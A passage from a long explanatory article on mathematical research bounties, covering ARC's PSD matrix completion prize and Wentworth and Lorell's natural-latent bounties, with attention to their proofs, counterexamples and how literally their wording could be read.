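Nobody could have won the prize this way, because the algorithm had to work for every set of entries, including adversarial ones. The harder cases were those with only part of the diagonal missing. In the public comments on ARC's announcement, the setter suggested treating a missing diagonal entry as infinite, which amounts to deleting its row and column. One reader replied with the matrix ((?, 1), (1, 0)). Deleting the first row and column leaves a single 0, which is PSD, but the full matrix has determinant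 −1 whatever value replaces the question mark, so it always has a negative eigenvalue. The setter proposed a special rule for zeros on the diagonal. Jacob Hilton then gave an example without any zeros, ((?, 1, 2), (1, 1, 1), (2, 1, 1)), for which deleting the row and column also fails.

Christiano changed the statement to say that the diagonal is known, which he said would save everyone from thinking about "weird corner cases". The copy of *Prizes for matrix completion problems* on ARC's website has the new wording, "including the diagonal".

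The tolerance for slightly negative eigenvalues would have covered both examples anyway. If the question mark is 1,000, the lowest eigenvalue is about −0.001 in the reader's matrix and −0.0005 in Hilton's, and larger numbers bring it arbitrarily close to zero. The shortcut was therefore wrong for exact completion but good enough for the problem ARC had set, so the restatement made the problem tidier but no harder.

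### Two other ways to miss the intent

The restatement left a wider gap in the next sentence of Question 1, where Christiano promised to accept a proof that the task is "at least as hard as dense matrix multiplication or PSD testing". If m equals n², the matrix has no blanks, so deciding whether it has a PSD completion is the same as testing whether it is PSD. On a literal reading, this special case alone proves that the task is at least as hard as PSD testing and earns $5,000.

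A proof based on the literal reading would have taught ARC nothing. When m is n², the time limit is n³, which is enough to test a full matrix by ordinary methods, so such a proof is compatible with a fast algorithm. A useful proof would have to show that a fast algorithm for matrices with few known entries would also give a faster test for full ones. ARC's published results mention no claim based on the literal reading, and most mathematicians would have understood what Christiano meant. Still, readers have to infer this, because his sentence doesn't limit the proof to sparse matrices.

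A later comment solved Question 2 if the diagonal entries need not match. For each requested position (i, j), the commenter builds a matrix that keeps the four entries of AAᵀ in rows and columns i and j and is zero elsewhere, then adds these matrices. Each one is PSD, so their sum is too, and the running time stays within nm. The requested off-diagonal entries are correct, but the sum counts each diagonal entry once for every requested entry in its row.

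In the example with three quantities, this method gives the second one a variance of 2 instead of 1. The variance of "first minus second plus third" rises from −0.6 to 0.4, which is a possible variance. But a quantity with 50 known covariances would get 50 times its true variance, and ARC's goal was to estimate variances. The commenter described the free diagonal as a restriction, so this was a partial solution, not an attempt to exploit the wording. The commenter also noted that the method works with the correct diagonal if each row has only one other requested entry.

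The wording of Question 2 never changed to include the diagonal, and it did not need to, because the entrant has A and can calculate all n diagonal entries in n² steps, which is within the limit. An adversary can also put the diagonal on the list of entries that must match. An entrant could have exploited the omission only by choosing which entries went on that list, and ARC's answer about adversarial inputs ruled that out.

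### How much precision should cost

The main disagreement was over ε. Under the announcement, the running time could grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε. If ε goes from a thousandth to a millionth, the logarithm doubles, but a running time proportional to 1/ε grows a thousandfold. This second kind of growth is called polynomial, and the notation Õ(nm) does not hide it.

A comment based on joint work with Somsubhro Bagchi argued that the logarithmic version would be difficult. One natural way to complete a matrix is to fill all the blanks with zeros, but this requires checking the lowest eigenvalue of a matrix that is mostly zeros. The known methods for this are too slow. Some repeatedly multiply the matrix by a vector, which takes only about m steps each time but needs a number of rounds polynomial in 1/ε. Others repeatedly square the matrix, which needs few rounds, but the zeros soon fill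 in and each squaring becomes as slow as multiplying full matrices.

The comment stressed that this suggests difficulty but doesn't prove it. The example with three quantities shows why. Filling the missing entries with zeros fails there even though other completions exist, so an algorithm for Question 1 need not determine whether the zero-filled matrix is PSD. According to a follow-up note, Christiano had "seemed ok with" polynomial dependence in conversation, as long as the running time was still nm in typical cases.

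ARC later made a similar concession in public, writing in the comments that it now strongly suspected the logarithmic version of Question 1 had no solution. It offered a prize of unspecified size for an algorithm that runs in time nm/ε and distinguishes partial matrices with no PSD completion from those with a completion whose lowest eigenvalue is at least ε times its highest. The algorithm could give either answer for cases in between. ARC added that it didn't expect new submissions to win and wouldn't recommend that anyone start. The announcement kept the logarithmic condition, so someone who read only that would have worked on a version ARC strongly suspected was impossible.

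Paul Christiano (2023), in *Matrix completion prize results*, closed the contest on 20 December without a complete solution to either question. ARC paid three partial prizes of $500:

- Elad Hazan solved a related problem and pointed ARC to a paper.
- Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos analysed the problem in a comment, apparently the one about precision.
- Shalev Ben-David reduced the problem to computing the gamma-2 norm, a measure of a matrix's size.

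Christiano guessed that polynomial dependence was possible but challenging to achieve. Nineteen days later, Rico Angell, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, submitted a paper claiming to achieve it for both questions.

### What Angell's paper achieves

*Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) treats Question 1 as a search for evidence that no completion exists, in the form of weights on the known entries. If the weights form a PSD matrix but the weighted sum of the entries is negative, no completion can exist. For example, if a 2×2 matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 2s elsewhere, weights of 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere give 1 + 1 − 2 − 2 = −2. Angell's algorithm improves the weights step by step, with a penalty if they stop being PSD.

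Ignoring logarithmic factors, Angell gives the running time for Question 1 as the smaller of nm/ε and m/ε^1.5. If n is 10,000 and m is 100,000, as before, that is about 3 billion when ε is 0.001, only three times nm. When ε is 0.000001, it is 100 trillion, or 100,000 times nm. So the method might be useful for rough answers, but it doesn't meet the condition in the announcement, and Angell doesn't claim that it does.

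His ε also differs from ARC's. In Question 2, his matrix is always exactly PSD, and ε limits how far its entries may be from the required values. ARC instead required the entries to match and allowed slightly negative eigenvalues. The difference doesn't matter here, because overwriting the m entries with their correct values cannot push any eigenvalue below −ε. The running time for Question 2 is then at most about nm/ε², if we accept the constants in his analysis.

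The analysis of Question 1 is weaker. Doubling all the weights doubles the penalised sum that Angell minimises, so if that sum is negative anywhere, it has no lowest value. His proof assumes that a lowest value exists, and his test checks whether it is above −ε. If we measure failure by how badly the entries must disagree, as in Question 2, his method seems to need about 1/ε² rounds, not the 1/ε he states. For both questions, he also treats the steepness of the penalised sum as a constant, although it can grow with n. These problems don't rule out polynomial dependence on ε, but they leave some doubt about whether the rest of the running time stays near nm.

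ARC does not seem to have replied publicly to the paper. Angell submitted it after the contest had closed, and he did not prove the result about eigenvalue ratios that ARC's revised offer was for, so it is hard to say whether the paper would have won anything if it had arrived in August.

### The property ARC stopped looking for

ARC also had less use for a solution by the time it closed the contest. *Matrix completion prize results* explains that in early 2023 ARC wanted an estimator whose guesses for vᵀAAᵀv would form a "non-negative quadratic function" of v. In the example with three quantities, v would be the weights 1, −1 and 1, and the guess would be the variance of that combination. ARC expected estimates to add up the way the quantities they estimate do, so the guesses for all v must come from a single matrix B. If none of the guesses may be negative, B has to be PSD. If the estimator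 has calculated m entries of AAᵀ, B also has to match them, which makes it a PSD completion.

ARC now expected that no natural estimator would have this property, because it would be too hard to compute. One reason was that nobody had found a simple solution, which is fairly weak evidence after a contest of a few months. ARC also cited a theorem by Eric Neyman about a broader requirement. Suppose an argument proves that some quantity f(x) is non-negative for *every* x. Neyman showed that no fast estimator can always respect such a proof and also have the other properties ARC wanted, unless P = PP. If these two classes of computational problems were equal, P would also equal NP, and very few researchers believe they are. The theorem gave ARC a reason to doubt that it should demand non-negative guesses for all v at once, though it does not show that either matrix question is unsolvable.

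Under the weaker requirement that ARC adopted, the estimator could fill the blank in the three-quantity example with 0 and still guess a variance of −0.6 for "first minus second plus third". But if someone supplied a proof that this variance cannot be negative, the estimator would have to raise its guess to at least 0, which would change B. Its guess for some other combination might still be negative until someone supplied a proof about that one. So B no longer has to be PSD, and ARC no longer needs a fast way to find a PSD completion for this purpose.

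Someone who solved Question 2 fairly in December would therefore have met a precise condition that no longer served its purpose, though it did express what ARC wanted in May. ARC had also offered to pay for help in deciding to give up, and it later described the contest as part of working out which properties it needed.

ARC has since found another formal property that an estimator could satisfy without serving its purpose. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In one version, if it has to guess what its estimate will be after it sees more arguments, it should give its current estimate. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues point out that a program could satisfy this "by fiat", by recognising questions about its own estimates and treating them as a special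 case. Partly for this reason, they also tried a different test, whether the estimator's errors average out to zero over a range of expressions.

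## The 2025 bounty on deterministic natural latents and the meaning of "comparable" error

ARC stated how much error it would accept in its matrix contest. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell left that partly open in their own bounty. On 21 April 2025, they offered $500 for a proof that whenever one kind of variable exists to within some error, a tidier kind exists to within a "comparable" error. The proof would take two lines if "comparable" could mean any size.

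### A coin with an unknown bias

A *latent variable* is a quantity that explains what people observe but is not itself observed directly. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The first batch helps predict the second only because it provides information about the bias. Someone who already knows the bias learns nothing more about the second batch from the first, so the bias *mediates* between the batches. The bias is also *redundant*, since either batch alone is enough to estimate it well. A variable with both properties is a *natural latent*.

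In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) use this idea to ask when two minds can translate each other's concepts. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about both batches but explain them with different latents. If Alice's latent is natural, any latent Bob uses must determine it. This is because Bob's latent must capture everything the batches have in common, which includes Alice's latent, since each batch determines it. Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee, because Bob could use either batch itself as his latent, so hers must be recoverable from each batch alone. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI system, this is close to the translation problem in ELK.

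The bias of the coin only roughly fits the definition, so we need a way to measure the misfit. Let X and Y be the two batches and Λ the latent. The conditional entropy H(Λ|X) is the number of bits that someone who knows X still needs, on average, to specify Λ. The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Λ) is the number of bits that X reveals about Y to someone who already knows Λ. A natural latent with error ε must have I(X;Y|Λ) ≤ ε, which is the mediation condition. For redundancy, Wentworth and Lorell have used two definitions:

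- A *stochastic* natural latent has I(X;Λ|Y) ≤ ε and I(Y;Λ|X) ≤ ε. Once you know one batch, the other has little to add about Λ.
- A *deterministic* natural latent has H(Λ|X) ≤ ε and H(Λ|Y) ≤ ε. Each batch alone almost settles the value of Λ.

The redundancy error is larger under the deterministic definition than under the stochastic one by H(Λ|X,Y), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after you have seen both batches. If we write the bias to 30 binary digits, a batch of 1,000 flips determines roughly the first four and leaves the rest to be guessed. Someone who has seen the first batch would need about 26 more bits to write the number out, and the second batch would supply only half a bit. The redundancy error is therefore 0.5 bits under the stochastic definition and about 26 under the deterministic one, and each further digit adds one bit to the deterministic error.

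Wentworth and Lorell wanted to get rid of such noise. A deterministic natural latent has another advantage, which *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* sets out. Any two of them for the same pair of observations nearly determine each other, so there is essentially only one. But the deterministic definition covers fewer cases, unless every stochastic natural latent comes with a deterministic one of similar quality. That was the conjecture. (In May 2025 they offered more money for a stronger one, about the largest variable that each observation determines on its own.)

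With no error, the conjecture is easy to prove. The possible values of X and Y fall into separate blocks, and within each block X and Y are independent. The block's label is a deterministic natural latent, and whatever else Λ contains is noise that we can throw away. With some error, there is no clear boundary between the useful digits and the noisy ones. Each digit we drop makes the latent easier to read from one batch, but leaves more of the link between the batches unexplained.

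### When any error will do

The coin example illustrates the trade-off if the bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. All figures below are in bits, and the table gives the larger redundancy error where the two differ.

| Latent | Mediation error | Stochastic redundancy error | Deterministic redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias to 30 binary digits | 0 | 0.5 | 26 |
| First binary digit of the bias | 2.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
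| A constant | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |
| A copy of the first batch | 0 | 722 | 722 |

The last two rows are degenerate. A constant is perfectly redundant because it can be known without looking at either batch, but it captures none of the 3.9 bits the batches share, so its mediation error is 3.9 bits. A copy of the first batch mediates perfectly, but reconstructing it from the second batch alone would take 722 bits. Both count as deterministic natural latents if the permitted error is large enough. When a reader asked about this, the setters agreed that with a large enough ε, perhaps one that grows with the size of the system, "the whole thing becomes trivial".

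They had therefore said in the offer that the deterministic latent's error should be roughly ε. An error of 2ε or 3ε would be fine, but accepting a much larger bound "may be a judgement call on our part". They were probably not interested in bounds that did not shrink to zero with ε, and they wanted the result to hold for large ε as well as small.

The requirement that the bound shrink to zero is enough to rule out an entry that always answers with a constant or a copy. Suppose two strings of 2k random bits have the same first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, so ε is 0, but a constant and a copy each have an error of k bits. Such an entry would fail no matter how large a multiple of ε the judges accepted.

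A proof with a real argument and a very large multiple was another matter, because the offer left it to the setters' judgement.

### The proof that Wentworth and Lorell withdrew

The setters worked on the problem themselves for most of the next four months. On 22 August 2025 they published a proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, with a bound of 9ε, and they evidently considered nine times the error comparable. They closed the bounty and added, presumably as a joke, that they would accept the $500 as a bonus.

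The proof depended on a lemma from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The lemma replaces Λ with a random guess at Λ based only on the second batch. One redundancy condition then holds exactly, because the guess does not use the first batch. Wentworth and Lorell claimed that the other redundancy error would grow at most about ninefold.

They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. They first made Λ blank most of the time, which shrinks all the errors in the same proportion. When the errors are tiny, the distributions being compared nearly agree, and the KL divergence between them is approximately a squared distance. The bound then follows from ordinary geometry.

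However, two distributions nearly agree in this sense only if the *ratio* of their probabilities is close to 1, and blanking out Λ does not change the ratio. If the two distributions assign probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 to an outcome, blanking might turn these into 0.002 and 0.001, which makes the difference tiny but leaves the ratio at 2.

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found the mistake in October. They had planned to try for the bounty, but the setters closed it just before they began, so they worked through the published proof instead. After about 20 hours they found a case in which the error grew more than tenfold. With Lorell's help, they strengthened it until the growth had no limit.

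These counterexamples are extremely degenerate, and in one version some outcomes have probabilities of around 10⁻⁹⁰. The setters had seen similar cases earlier and blamed rounding errors in their software, and Harwood and Gillen suspected the same at first. But the lemma was supposed to hold for every distribution without zero probabilities, and the setters did not argue that it was only meant for reasonable ones. Within days they estimated a more than 80 percent chance that the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory", and they wrote "Nope, nevermind" under their note about the $500.

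The damage was smaller than Wentworth and Lorell feared. Their main theorems start from the deterministic definition, so they don't need the conjecture. On 31 October Lorell also proved a version of the lemma with a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. It never exceeds one bit, so rare outcomes add less to the error. With this measure, each error after resampling is at most five times the sum of the original three. Lorell wasn't sure whether he was entitled to switch measures. The formulas in the offer used KL divergence, so an outsider who switched would have proved a different statement, even if it was a sensible one.

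### How small the multiple could be

Harwood and Gillen then worked on the conjecture itself. By January 2026 they had no general proof but good numerical evidence that it was true. For many pairs of observations, they used a computer to search for the best stochastic latent and the best deterministic one, then compared the sum of the three errors for each. The worst ratio they found was about 1.82.

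That ratio comes from two fair bits that agree 89 percent of the time. The best deterministic latent, which can be either a constant or a copy of one of the bits, has a total error of 0.50 bits, against about 0.28 for the best stochastic one. So for some pairs of observations, a correct proof has to use a degenerate latent because no better deterministic one exists.

The offer was stricter than these sums because it limited each of the three errors separately. One reader considered two fair bits that agree about 90 percent of the time and have a stochastic latent whose errors are all within 0.091 bits. A copy of one bit has an error 5.2 times that bound, and a constant has an error 5.8 times the bound. Another reader found that a variable recording whether both bits are 1 lowers the ratio to about 2.6, but said it was easy to find other examples where every candidate they tried had a ratio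 above 5. If no other candidate does better in those examples, nobody could have proved a bound of 2ε or 3ε, and the setters would have had to judge whether the error in any correct proof was "comparable".

Under an even stricter reading of "comparable", no single error may grow by more than a fixed factor and the mediation error may not grow at all. The claim is false under that reading. The bits that agree 89 percent of the time give a counterexample, with a stochastic latent that reveals the first bit 1 percent of the time and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 0.495 bits and its redundancy errors add up to 0.005. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.500, which is slightly too large. Every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors that total at least 0.5, a hundred times the stochastic latent's total, and we can make that factor as large as we like by revealing the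 bit less often.

### A constant of 1,771

On 11 August 2026 Lorell announced a new proof. He had spent about a month getting AI language models to write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. He did not write it out in prose, because he thought it too ugly for anyone to read. The theorem covers any two observations with finitely many possible values. For any latent, however noisy, there is a deterministic latent whose three errors total at most 1,771 times the sum of the original latent's stochastic errors.

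Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem as written in the code, but not that the code states the theorem its author had in mind. One reader raised this concern. Another had already written his own formal version of the conjecture, without AI and before Lorell's announcement, and he connected Lorell's proof to it with a little extra code. This is good evidence that the announced theorem and the verified one are the same.

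A contributor soon reported the first improvement, saying that an AI model had brought the constant down to 698. A reader posted a check by another model, Claude Opus 5, which found that the new code was valid but that its two main theorems still had 1,771. The 698 apparently came from an intermediate result that nobody had yet carried through to the main theorems. Later work reduced the constant to 96. A participant also reported that it must be at least 1.948, a little above the worst ratio that Harwood and Gillen had found.

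These numbers multiply the sum of the stochastic errors, whereas the offer uses a multiple of ε. If each stochastic error is at most ε, their sum can be 3ε, so a constant of 1,771 guarantees only that each deterministic error is below 5,313ε. A constant of 96 lowers that bound to 288ε.

Under the offer's wording, whether an outsider won the $500 with this proof would have depended on the judgement call. The proof meets every firm requirement in the offer. The bound holds for all ε and shrinks to zero as ε does, and the proof is much more rigorous than the setters asked for. Mathematicians often call two quantities comparable when their ratio stays below some fixed number, however large, and in that sense the conjecture is now a theorem. But the offer also said "roughly ε", and few people would describe 5,313ε that way.

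It fits the intent better, at least in theory. The stated motive was to find out whether researchers lose generality by working only with deterministic latents. Any fixed constant is enough to settle that, because it means a sequence of ever better stochastic latents always comes with a sequence of ever better deterministic ones.

A constant in the hundreds or thousands is close to useless for anyone who works with data. With two single-bit observations, either a constant latent or a copy of one observation has a total error of half a bit or less. Lorell's theorem therefore adds nothing unless the stochastic errors total less than 0.0003 bits, or about 0.005 bits with the constant of 96. In the coin example, the 30-digit bias has a total stochastic error of 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 1,771 bits. Using the number 7 as the latent gives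 a total error of 3.9 bits, and it would still meet the bound with batches of 2^2,000 flips.

Lorell seems to see it much the same way. He was glad to have a finite constant, but called 1,771 "significantly worse" than the previous year's 9. His first priority was to lower it to between 2 and 5, and his second was to find a proof that people could understand. One participant in the discussion said a small constant would matter even to a theorist, because if the true value is about 2, a proof that only reaches 500 probably has little to do with why the conjecture is true.

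So the 2026 proof is closer to a partial solution than to an entry that meets only the wording, because it gives the setters much of what they wanted, but it is doubtful that it meets the wording. Nobody had to rule on it, since its author was one of the setters, and nobody appears to have received the $500. Harwood and Gillen saved the setters from building on a false theorem, but the offer did not cover this. It mentioned a possible part payment for a counterexample to the conjecture, and they had refuted only the setters' proof of it. It is unclear whether "Nope, nevermind" reopened the bounty.

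## The 2025 bounty on maximal redundant variables and its counterexamples

The month after their first bounty, Wentworth and Lorell posted another for a stronger conjecture in *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*. They offered $500 for the new conjecture and $500 for the old one, which would follow from a good enough proof of the new one. They again left the permitted error partly to their own judgement. But this time the conjecture is false, however generously their terms are read.

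### The largest variable that two observations share

Suppose two newspapers report the same football match. Both print the score, so a reader of one learns nothing more about the score from the other. The score is a *redund*, a variable about which either of two observations gives as much information as both together. The name of the winning team is also a redund, but an interview printed in only one paper is not.

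A variable Γ is a redund of the observations X₁ and X₂, with error ε, when I(X₁;Γ|X₂) ≤ ε and I(X₂;Γ|X₁) ≤ ε. A stochastic natural latent must meet these same redundancy conditions and also explain everything the observations have in common.

A *maximal redund* Ω contains nearly all the information about the data that any other redund contains. For the newspapers, it would be everything that both of them reported. Wentworth and Lorell set three conditions, where X stands for both observations together:

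- **Commonality:** Ω is itself a redund, so I(X₁;Ω|X₂) and I(X₂;Ω|X₁) are small.
- **Maximality:** For every redund Γ with error at most ε, I(X;Γ|Ω) is small. Someone who knows Ω can learn little more about Γ from the data.
- **Near-determinism:** H(Ω|X) is small, so the data almost settle the value of Ω.

A copy of either observation meets the last two conditions. If Ω is X₁, the data determine it. Someone who knows X₁ can learn more about Γ only from X₂, and the definition of a redund limits that to ε. This works for any pair of observations, but the copy also contains everything private to X₁, such as the interview, so it can fail commonality badly. The difficulty is removing the private information without losing information about any redund.

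When the error is zero, the block labels from the first conjecture also solve this problem. An exact redund has the same distribution throughout a block of connected values, so the label tells you as much about the redund as the data could.

One reader suggested combining all the redunds into a single variable. One of the bounty's setters replied that this works in the exact case, but that in the approximate case the combined variable can have much more entropy, given the data, than any one redund. Each redund may add a small error, and the number of redunds is unlimited.

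### "Reasonable" bounds and payment for counterexamples

Wentworth and Lorell asked for a proof with "reasonable error bounds". They expected the errors in the three conditions to scale with ε, ideally as small constant multiples of ε, and said that multiples like 2 or 3 "would definitely suffice". As in the first offer, the bounds also had to hold for large ε, and Wentworth and Lorell would judge whether a larger multiple was acceptable.

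A prospective entrant listed precision as one of the question's attractions, but noted that it was "Not as precise as could be, given the freedom of 'reasonable'". That freedom mattered less than one might expect, because the offer required the error to scale with ε for *any* two random variables, however large.

Lorell posted a note to bounty hunters about the phrase "approximately deterministic function" in the third condition, because a misunderstanding had "come up twice". The phrase means that the entropy of the function's value is very small once you know the data, but not necessarily zero. For example, a variable that copies one bit of the data but randomly flips it with probability 1 in 1,000 has about 0.011 bits of entropy left. It qualifies if the permitted error is at least that large, even though it is not strictly a function of the data. Lorell did not change the formula, which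 already had this meaning.

The setters also said they might split the bounty among people who posted important intermediate steps toward a proof, to encourage entrants to share them. They might pay part of it for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it "kills hope of any theorem vaguely along the lines intended".

That last clause makes the intent part of the test. A counterexample could earn little if it defeats only the exact wording, and more if it also defeats the nearby theorems. The setters gave no amounts and did not list the nearby theorems, so an entrant had to work out which ones the setters would have accepted.

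They did explain why they wanted the result. Their theorem about translating between two minds uses stochastic functions, whose output can be partly random, and it needs an awkward assumption that the two sets of latents interact only through the environment. With deterministic latents, they could drop that assumption and what one of them called the "messiest and least-compelling parts" of the paper. They also hoped to connect natural latents to their earlier Telephone Theorem and make them easier to compute.

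### A thousand slightly unreliable coins

The first counterexample came from a commenter who had independently run into nearly the same problem, which they described as a generalization of Gács–Körner common information. That classical measure counts only the information that each of two variables determines exactly. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* contrasts the classical definitions of shared information, which disagree with each other and with mutual information.

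A little noise destroys exact agreement. If two coins match 99 percent of the time, all four combinations of heads and tails can still occur, so their values form a single block and the label is a constant. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* makes the same point about natural latents, whose exact versions disappear with one percent noise. The two coins still share about 0.92 bits of mutual information.

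Similar results are decades old. Muchnik's *On common information* (1998) gave an easier proof of a theorem by Gács and Körner that two strings can have common information which no third string can "materialize". Such results do not refute the conjecture by themselves. When another reader linked to an impossibility result, a setter answered that a maximal redund need not capture all the shared information, only what other redunds capture. If there were no informative redunds, a constant would be a maximal redund.

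The commenter proposed using redunds that are acceptable one at a time but not together. Each contains "toxic" information, in which the shared part can't be separated from a private part. Suppose X₁ is a row of n fair coins and X₂ is a second row in which each coin matches its partner in X₁ 99 percent of the time. Someone who sees one coin still lacks 0.081 bits about its partner. A copy of any one coin is therefore a redund with error 0.081, and we can set ε to that value.

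The two rows then have at least n independent redunds, one for each coin in the first row. A maximal redund has to account for all of them. If it copies the whole first row, its private information is 0.081 bits per coin, or 81 bits for 1,000 coins, whereas the setters' limit of 3ε would be 0.24 bits.

The commenter acknowledged that this was not yet a proof. A better-chosen variable might keep most of the shared information and discard the private part. The commenter thought such a variable was obviously impossible, because "the universe isn't that kind", but gave proving it low priority. The comment included an attempted proof by OpenAI's o3, which the commenter had not verified.

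The missing step is fairly short. Since the pairs of coins are independent, the commonality error of Ω for the whole rows is at least the sum of its errors for the separate pairs:

I(X₁;Ω|X₂) ≥ I(X₁,₁;Ω|X₂,₁) + … + I(X₁,ₙ;Ω|X₂,ₙ),

where X₁,ⱼ and X₂,ⱼ are the two coins in pair j. The same holds with the rows exchanged. If the total has to stay below a fixed limit while n grows, the errors for at least one pair must become arbitrarily small. But an exact redund over a single pair carries no information about it, because the pair has only one block. As its errors shrink to zero, Ω must therefore tell us less and less about that pair. Maximality requires the opposite, that Ω nearly settle every coin.

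Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to differences in probability, gives a lower bound on the error. If Ω leaves no more than 0.24 bits of uncertainty about a coin, Ω's two commonality errors for that pair total at least 0.008 bits. Two errors within 3ε could total only 0.48 bits, and sixty pairs are enough to break that limit. With 1,000 pairs, the errors total at least 8 bits.

The argument also rules out larger multiples of ε, and any other bound that depends only on ε and shrinks to zero with it. As long as the permitted maximality error is below one bit, we can keep ε fixed and add coins until the commonality error exceeds any chosen limit. We can also make ε as small as we like by making the coins more reliable, as long as they still sometimes disagree.

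The coin example is not a degenerate case. Like the coins, two photographs of the same scene contain many separate details that nearly match, and someone looking for a theory of shared concepts would want it to cover them.

### Letting the error grow with the shared information

The simplest repair the commenter proposed is to let the commonality error of Ω grow with the amount of shared information Ω captures. A copy of the whole row has 1,000 times as much private information as a copy of one coin, but also 1,000 times as much shared information. About 92 percent of either copy is shared, so it seems unfair to accept one and reject the other.

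This is better than letting the error grow with the size of the data. The commonality error from copying X₁ is never larger than the entropy of X₁, so a bound that large would make the conjecture trivial. A bound tied to shared information would still rule out the copy in most cases where X₁ is mainly private.

The commenter then suggested judging every redund by the fraction of its information that is shared, but this creates another problem. Suppose X₁ and X₂ share 99 random bits, and X₁ also has 9,900 private bits. The shared bits plus any one private bit make a variable that is 99 percent shared, so it would pass a test that allows 1 percent private information. There are 9,900 such variables. To account for all of them to within a small fraction of a bit, Ω must contain nearly all the private bits, and then only about 1 percent of Ω is shared.

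The setters would also have to measure maximality proportionally to close that gap. If Ω may miss one bit of a hundred-bit redund, the 99 common bits are enough. Nobody appears to have settled whether the conjecture holds with both changes.

Another suggestion was to restrict the conjecture to variables structured roughly like a sparse hierarchical graph, on the theory that the real world tends to produce those. But the rows of coins are already very sparse, since each coin depends only on its partner, so the restriction would have to exclude them for lacking hierarchy. It is not obvious why hierarchy would stop small errors from adding up.

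### A message that sometimes disappears

In 2026 Grisha Pochuev posted a different counterexample, with a preprint and code to check it. He claimed it refutes the "dimension-free linear formulation" of the conjecture, in which every error is at most a fixed multiple of ε, no matter how large the data are.

In his construction, X₁ is a string of n random bits, and X₂ is the same string except that with probability ε it is blank. Each bit of the string is a redund with error ε, because X₁ always determines the bit and X₂ determines it unless X₂ is blank. According to Pochuev's comment, maximality requires Ω to retain information about all n bits even when X₂ is blank, which leads to an error of order nε.

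That is too strong for long strings, as we can see by letting Ω be a copy of X₂. This copy is exactly a function of the data, and its maximality error is at most ε. It has a commonality error only because someone who knows the string doesn't know whether X₂ is blank. That uncertainty is h(ε), the entropy of a yes-or-no answer that is "yes" with probability ε, and it does not depend on n. The table compares the commonality errors of the two copies for a string of 1,000 bits.

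| Probability of a blank, ε | Copy of X₁, in bits | Copy of X₂, in bits | Copy of X₂, as a multiple of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.081 | 8.1 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.011 | 11.4 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.000021 | 21.4 |

For ε = 0.01, an error of order nε would be about 10 bits, but 0.081 bits is enough, even for a longer string with the same ε.

The last column shows why Pochuev's conclusion still holds. The error h(ε) approaches zero more slowly than ε, so h(ε)/ε grows without limit, roughly like log₂(1/ε). Therefore, no fixed multiple of ε bounds the error of a copy of X₂ for all ε.

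Other variables have the same problem. Suppose the string has 1,000 bits, the probability ε of a blank is one in a million, and Ω satisfies both commonality and maximality within 3ε. When X₂ is blank, everything Ω reveals about the string counts toward its commonality error. Since blanks have probability ε, Ω can carry at most 3 bits about the string in those cases. It must then carry almost no information about at least one of the 1,000 bits.

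Maximality requires Ω to determine that bit too, with at most 3ε of uncertainty on average. If Ω gave no sign of whether X₂ was blank, a guess of the bit from Ω would be wrong about once in two million cases, leaving roughly 11ε of uncertainty. Ω therefore has to indicate when a blank has probably occurred. But X₁ contains no information about blanks, so the indication adds to the other commonality error. A complete record of the blanks adds 21.4ε, and a vaguer one that is still clear enough for maximality adds less than that but more than 3ε.

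The figure of nε is correct in a narrower setting, where the string has a fixed length and blanks become rarer. The necessary error then approaches nε, because recording the blanks eventually introduces more error than keeping the whole string. So whatever multiple C the setters accepted, one could choose a string with many more than C bits and then make ε small enough that the necessary error exceeds Cε. Pochuev also observed that his argument doesn't need the near-determinism condition. The argument about the coins doesn't need it either, so the conjecture would still fail if Ω were allowed to be partly random.

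Pochuev's construction therefore refutes every bound that is a constant multiple of ε, but it does not rule out a bound like h(ε). The setters might well have accepted such a bound, because they had written that small constant multiples were ideal but not the only possibility, and h(ε) shrinks to zero as ε does and does not depend on the string's length.

The coins rule out that possibility, because if their reliability stays fixed, h(ε) stays fixed too, while the unavoidable commonality error grows with every added pair. This makes the earlier, less formal counterexample the more damaging one. Both repairs based on shared information would also rule out Pochuev's example, because only a fraction ε of X₁ is private, the same as for each of its bits.

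### Who might have earned the partial payment

The coin example has the stronger claim under the clause about killing hope, because it refutes the theorem the setters wanted as well as the multiples they named. But the commenter left out the decisive step, warned of possible holes, and did not ask for money. Pochuev asked directly how the setters would assess his example under the counterexample clause. His example refutes less, but it would still have shown a setter who was counting on a constant multiple that this was impossible.

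Both results meet the problem's intent as well as its wording. They answer the question the setters asked, and the setters could use the answer to choose a better question. The conjecture's failure does little harm to the main use the setters had in mind, which was to simplify their translation theorem. A weaker conjecture about natural latents would be enough for that, and Lorell's August 2026 proof establishes it, although with a large constant. The setters do lose a more general tool that they had expected to use in several other places.

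The setters answered several questions under the offer, but no public reply to either counterexample or sign of a payment has turned up. The amount available is also uncertain. Wentworth and Lorell cut this bounty from $1,000 to $500 when they claimed the first bounty themselves, and did not reverse the cut after withdrawing their proof.

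## Two contests with empirical tasks: inverse scaling and reverse-engineering a network

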